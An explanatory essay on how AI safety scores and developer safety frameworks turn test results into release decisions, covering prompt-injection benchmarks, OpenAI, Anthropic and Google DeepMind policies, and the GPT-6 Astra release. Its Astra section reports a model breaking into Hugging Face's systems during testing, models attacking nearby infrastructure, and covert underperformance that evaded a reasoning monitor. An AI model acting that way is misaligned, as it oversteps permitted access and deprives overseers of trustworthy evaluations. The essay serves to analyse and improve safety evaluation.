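Safety scores can also improve when nobody games them and no model recognises the test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on tests of general ability. Many of the safety scores closely followed general ability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one without doing any safety work. The models in the study are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful, because a safety score that rises no faster than general ability would predict is poor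 evidence that the developer's safety work succeeded.

### Replacing a worn-out test

The obvious way to fix an overused test is to replace it. Anthropic had for some time reported its models' resistance to prompt injection on the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute. Thousands of people had refined attacks against the models of the time, and Gray Swan kept a selection of attacks that worked on several of those models. The benchmark covers 19 scenarios and estimates an attacker's chance of succeeding within 1, 10 or 100 attempts.

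By June 2026, Claude models had scored close to the best possible result on ART for several releases, and Claude Mythos Preview's attack success rate was near zero. Anthropic therefore stopped using ART as its main benchmark for comparing its models with other developers' models. When every new model scores almost zero, the test can no longer show which is better.

The replacement for ART, also from Gray Swan and partners, has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios that are more realistic than ART's. It also covers coding and computer use, while ART covered only agents that use tools. The attacks aim at harm that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments. They succeed more often than the old ones, so differences between models show up after fewer attempts.

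A new test can be unfair to the models used to develop it. Competitors had developed the attacks against a group of models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the organisers kept the attacks that worked across models. Those two models therefore faced attacks shaped partly around their own weaknesses. Anthropic warns that their results are not directly comparable with those of later models. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6, but this benchmark can't show how much of the difference is a real improvement.

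A one-week contest offers a cleaner comparison. Gray Swan paid expert attackers for successful prompt injections in 11 new scenarios and did not tell them which model they were attacking.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% |

The contest was a second test that nobody had prepared for, and far fewer attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 than against its predecessor. This is good evidence that Sonnet 5's improvement extends beyond old attacks, and better evidence of that kind than Opus 5's zero in the browser test, which used attacks developed on an older model. The percentages are less informative because the contest rules lowered all of them. Each competitor could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, but failed attempts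 had no similar limit.

Contests are expensive, and once the organisers publish the attacks, developers can train on them. Secret tests last longer but make it harder for outsiders to check the results. They also leak, because testing a model on its developer's servers shows the developer the questions. NAEP avoids some of these problems by keeping many questions secret and attaching no rewards to the results. An AI equivalent would be a test that a developer doesn't use for training, advertising or release decisions. That would make its results more trustworthy, but the developer would have to resist using them.

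### When scores from different years don't compare

When a test is replaced, the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Suppose the email agent scored 5.4% last year and this year's version scores 18% on a new, harder test. The increase may be due to a worse agent or to the harder test, and the two scores alone can't be used to tell which. The district that changed its mathematics test in 1987 had the same problem.

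The team can find out whether the agent has improved by running last year's version on the new test. If attacks succeed against the old version 30% of the time, the new one is a clear improvement, but if they succeed only 12% of the time, the agent has become weaker. In Anthropic's September coding tests, readers could attribute Sonnet 5's much higher attack success rate to the stronger attacker only because the same model had faced both attackers.

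Such reruns are possible only if the company keeps the old agent working, which it may be unable to do if a supplier has withdrawn the model inside it. Alternatively, the company can run both tests side by side for a while, as Anthropic did when it reported ART once more next to its replacement. But this comparison is of little use if every model already scores almost zero on the old test, because nobody can then work out what an old 5% would correspond to on the new one. The company should therefore introduce a replacement while the old test still separates good models from bad ones.

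The managers also need a new limit, because they chose 10% for the old test, and on the new one it might block every agent they have ever released. If they choose the new limit after seeing the 18%, they will be tempted to choose 20%. They should set it beforehand, using the old agent's result on the new test and their experience of how much harm that agent did in use.

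## How AI developers' safety frameworks turn results into decisions

The email agent's managers compare one score with one limit. The largest AI developers instead use safety frameworks, which are published rules linking test results to safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Such frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

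AI developers' safety frameworks deal only with extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so an email agent that leaked one firm's files would fall far below it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't average their test results into a score, but each company must still reduce many results to a yes-or-no decision, which reintroduces some of the faults of aggregate scores.

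### OpenAI's scorecard of 2023

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, used a scorecard with four categories. The company rated each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, once before safeguards and once after. The worst rating in any category became the model's overall level. OpenAI could release a model only if its overall level after safeguards was medium or low, and could develop it further only if that level was high or lower. The rating before safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model against theft.

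Here is how an invented model might have fared:

| Category | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | Medium |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | High | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |
| **Overall (worst category)** | **High** | **Medium: OpenAI may release it** |

If OpenAI had numbered the levels from 1 to 4 and averaged them, this model would have been rated medium even without safeguards. The worst-category rule prevents low ratings in some categories from offsetting a high rating in another. But the release then depends on a single rating, the "medium" for weapons after safeguards.

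That cell was weaker than it looked because OpenAI reran the capability tests on the safeguarded model. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a set of dangerous questions, and training then makes it refuse 95% of them. Its score falls to about 3.5%, as if it lacked the knowledge, but anyone with a reliable jailbreak can still get answers to 70% of the questions. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and dropped it.

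### What the 2025 revision changed

OpenAI's revision, dated 15 April 2025, has only two levels. A model is High in a category if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical ones need them during development too. OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its decisions.

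A decision now goes through these steps:

1. Every model covered by the framework takes automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a result that OpenAI has decided in advance would suggest a dangerous capability.
2. Staff put the results, and any doubts about them, into a Capabilities Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the model has reached a level, or asks for deeper research such as expert testing.
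3. If the model has reached a level, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has no veto. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and may decide without it.

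The group uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" as well as the thresholds to decide the level. OpenAI regards any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. That is the right way to read a test, but OpenAI's rule for low results is more relaxed, since the group may conclude that a model isn't High and end its assessment there if the automated tests stay below their thresholds.

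*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the revision, describes the loss of the lower levels as a drawback because they helped readers compare models that were all safe enough to release. The complaint is fair, but four levels would still hide most of the detail. A model that only just reaches High and one that only just misses Critical get the same label, and readers can tell them apart only if OpenAI publishes the underlying results.

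The revision also changed the categories OpenAI tracks, which are now biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI removed persuasion, saying it doesn't fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through usage policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Basing decisions on the worst category only guards against dangers that a framework tracks, so a model that is very good at manipulation could trigger safeguards under Google DeepMind's framework but not OpenAI's, even with the same test results.

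The latest published version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still appears to be from April 2025, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It is less clear who does the assessments, because the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

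### Anthropic and the capability it could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to act on an ambiguous test result. Under its policy at the time, a model crossed the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model past that threshold needed safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, which included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters aimed at weapons requests.

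Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was past the threshold. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, so it applied the stronger safeguards. Its policy required it to treat a model as above the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. This is the same choice as assuming that every attack on the email agent's untested surfaces would succeed. If Anthropic had counted the missing evidence as zero risk, it would have released Opus 4 with weaker protection.

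Caution was fairly easy in this case because Anthropic had been preparing the safeguards, and the filters affected so few topics that most customers would hardly notice a false alarm. It would have been much harder at a level whose safeguards didn't exist yet. At the time, the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't provide the required safeguards, so an inconclusive test might have stopped the company while its competitors carried on.

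Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, and version 3.4, effective 8 July, keeps the same basic structure. Anthropic now separates its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans. It sets itself goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publishes periodic Risk Reports. These reports describe what its models can do, how they could cause harm and which safeguards are in place, and assess the overall risk.

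The roadmap mostly tracks Anthropic's own work. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic recorded that it had launched a set of ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A company can meet every goal of this kind without showing that any particular model is safe. The Risk Reports come closer to a release decision, and a written argument can include doubts that a level would hide. But a verdict on overall risk is also a form of aggregation, and the writers don't state the weights behind it.

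Outside review could partly make up for this. Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and the company needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

Opinions of Anthropic's new policy differ. GovAI thinks that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, though whether the change does any good will depend on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. Both points can be true. A promise that would have failed under pressure gave false assurance, but without it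 Anthropic is no longer obliged to stop after a bad test result while other companies continue.

### Google DeepMind's earlier alarm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, defines Critical Capability Levels for separate kinds of danger. A level marks the point at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. Early-warning tests are meant to alert the company before a model reaches that point. The company then considers the evidence as a whole and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable.

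Since 17 April 2026 the framework has also had Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, explains that these lower levels trigger a proportionate assessment and matching safeguards once a risk becomes significant. Google DeepMind added them a year after OpenAI removed its "low" and "medium" levels, which had no consequences attached. The new levels also distinguish a model approaching a critical level from one nowhere near it.

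According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind can't deploy a model broadly until an internal governance body approves a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough for the planned use. ConductAtlas also reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges some of its monitoring tools are still in development.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
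|---|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | Dangerous capabilities in three categories, then safeguards | Capabilities, threats and safeguards together | Dangerous capabilities by domain, then safeguards |
| Does it combine categories? | No | Yes, in a written judgement of overall risk | No |
| What triggers safeguards | A High or Critical level | Risks the company identifies, with no promise to pause alone | A tracked or critical level |
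| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal group | Company leaders, with outside review if the trust requests it | An internal governance body |
| If evidence is inconclusive | The advisory group can order deeper tests or assume the higher level | In 2025, Anthropic assumed the higher level | Lower levels start the assessment early |

All three leave the final decision inside the company.

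### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company had rated Critical in any category, so it is a good test of how the company's safety framework works at that rating.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. OpenAI tightened its security at once and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, it acted before it was sure. By 1 September it had more evidence, and *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold.

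A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives several kinds of evidence, which don't all support the same conclusion.

| Test | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting 41 known flaws in a browser's code engine | Full score | The model may have met the flaws in training |
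| 226 challenges set by Irregular, a security company | 86 solved (34 by the previous model) | No success against fully hardened targets |
| Attack on a hardened browser, without expert guidance | Working attack on the official release after 41 hours | One product |
| Attack on a hardened operating system, without expert guidance | Working attack within 12 hours | One product |

The full score in the first row is the least informative. In one of those tasks, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one, which it recalled by catalogue number. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws during that test.

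Irregular's results alone might have supported a lower rating, since Astra solved only 38% of the challenges and none of the seven hardest. It is also not obvious that two products count as "many". OpenAI chose the stricter level because it gave more weight to the model having broken into a fully protected browser and operating system. This was sensible, since a 38% average would be a poor summary of a model that can do that.

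### How three tests out of four became High

Test scores mattered more in the biology assessment. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Astra often refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated each score with refusals counted as correct answers.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
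| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its plain scores and three with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. A refusal doesn't show whether a model knows the answer, and OpenAI assumed here that it did. Under the 2023 scorecard, the same refusals could have counted as evidence of safety.

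OpenAI assesses each category separately, so a good result in biology can't make up for a bad one in cybersecurity. Within each category, it combines the test results by judgement, with no rule that passing three out of four tests means a High rating. It is considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because models now do so well on them that they may no longer be informative.

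Four other tests concern the Critical level. Astra scored below the threshold on all of them, but the margins varied a good deal. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell will assemble. The best version scored 0.45 against 0.75 on a test about how coronaviruses enter cells. The label "Not Critical" covers both results and doesn't show this difference. OpenAI admits that setting thresholds for its three newest tests was difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

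An older test shows why a low score needs checking. Astra scored 0.0% on it, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because the name of a setting in the test environment had let some interim versions of the model infer a fact that the testers meant to hide.

In the third category, AI self-improvement, Astra fixed 78% of a set of real faults in OpenAI's research experiments. This was below OpenAI's threshold for High, and OpenAI rated the model below High overall.

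### The safeguards carried the decision

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated High or Critical if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the decision to release Astra depended on its safeguards and could not be made from these ratings alone. OpenAI describes the final steps briefly. Its internal Safeguards Report informed the advisory group's recommendation, and the leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The card contains a public summary of that report, without details that might help attackers.

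These are some of the main results it cites:

- Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met the criteria for a serious one. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour, and the testers also assessed how far it reduced the model's abilities.
- OpenAI's own testers did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and is still testing these.
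- SecureBio, a non-profit, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model.
- A monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can pause or stop a conversation, though not in every product.

The outside companies could see which safeguard had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and they found more. The two results are hard to reconcile if a reader takes the outside one as a plain zero. The outside result is good news about attackers with similar access and time, but the card doesn't give a success rate based on it.

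OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, but the other 8.5% got through. If an attacker could make 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 83%. The real chance should be lower, because the figure covers only the model's own refusals, and an attacker must also get past filters, monitors and account bans. Someone has to judge whether all these safeguards together are enough, and the announcement doesn't give a pass mark for any of them.

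The risk of the model acting on its own was harder to assess. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI used that incident to design a new test of whether a model would attack nearby infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. The previous model, with its production safeguards off, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra attempted it in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

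Astra is also better at hiding its behavior. When testers told it to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all cases for the previous model. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This affects the capability ratings as well as the safeguards, because "below High" and "not Critical" both depend on the model having tried during testing. OpenAI notes that the evasion mostly appeared under instruction, and that a monitor with access to the model's actions caught every attack in one of the tests.

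The framework treats deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards as "research categories", which have no High or Critical level of their own. For underperformance, it suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes it or using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do at full effort. For undermining safeguards, it suggests requiring a case that the safeguards would hold up even against a model with this ability, but only if the model is already High or Critical in another category. Astra was, but a model equally good at evading monitors and weaker at hacking and biology might not have faced the same requirement.

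### A standard set after the fact

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

Neither happened quite as written. OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Smaller-scale work on Astra continued under tighter controls. On 18 August the company still described the update as something it would do, and it released the model sixteen days later.

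OpenAI clearly did a great deal in those weeks, at considerable cost, and it may have written a Critical standard for internal use. But its published framework gives example safeguards only for High, so outsiders can read what OpenAI did for Astra but can't compare it with a standard for sufficient safeguards published in advance.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. It also argued that a framework isn't much of a commitment if it doesn't state how much assurance it requires.

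### Why developers want judgement, and what critics answer

Developers have good reasons not to rely on thresholds alone. A mechanical rule would have accepted Astra's full score on contaminated tasks, and would have counted the model as below the tacit-knowledge threshold because it refused to answer. Tests become less informative over time, and OpenAI wants its advisory group to consider how reliable a result is as well as how high. Evidence can also be inconclusive, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.

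Critics reply that outsiders can't check a judgement the way they can check a threshold. If a company promises not to release a model that scores above 30%, anyone who sees it release one that scored 35% knows that it broke the promise. If it promises to minimise risk "sufficiently", it can justify almost any release. The people judging also work for the company that wants to sell the model, and commercial pressure can openly influence the decision. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

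The Astra release gives some support to both sides. When the evidence about the level of danger was mixed, OpenAI used its judgement to choose the more cautious rating each time, and it published enough numbers for readers to see this. OpenAI also relied on its judgement of the safeguards when it decided to release Astra, but the full report behind that judgement is private. The critics' objection is therefore much stronger for the safeguards, which were also the basis for the release decision.

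OpenAI's own framework already contains part of the remedy, since it calls for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard and a method for measuring it. OpenAI could publish those thresholds before it tests the next model, keeping secret only the details that would help an attacker. It could still overrule them, for instance if a test proved faulty, but it would have to explain why.
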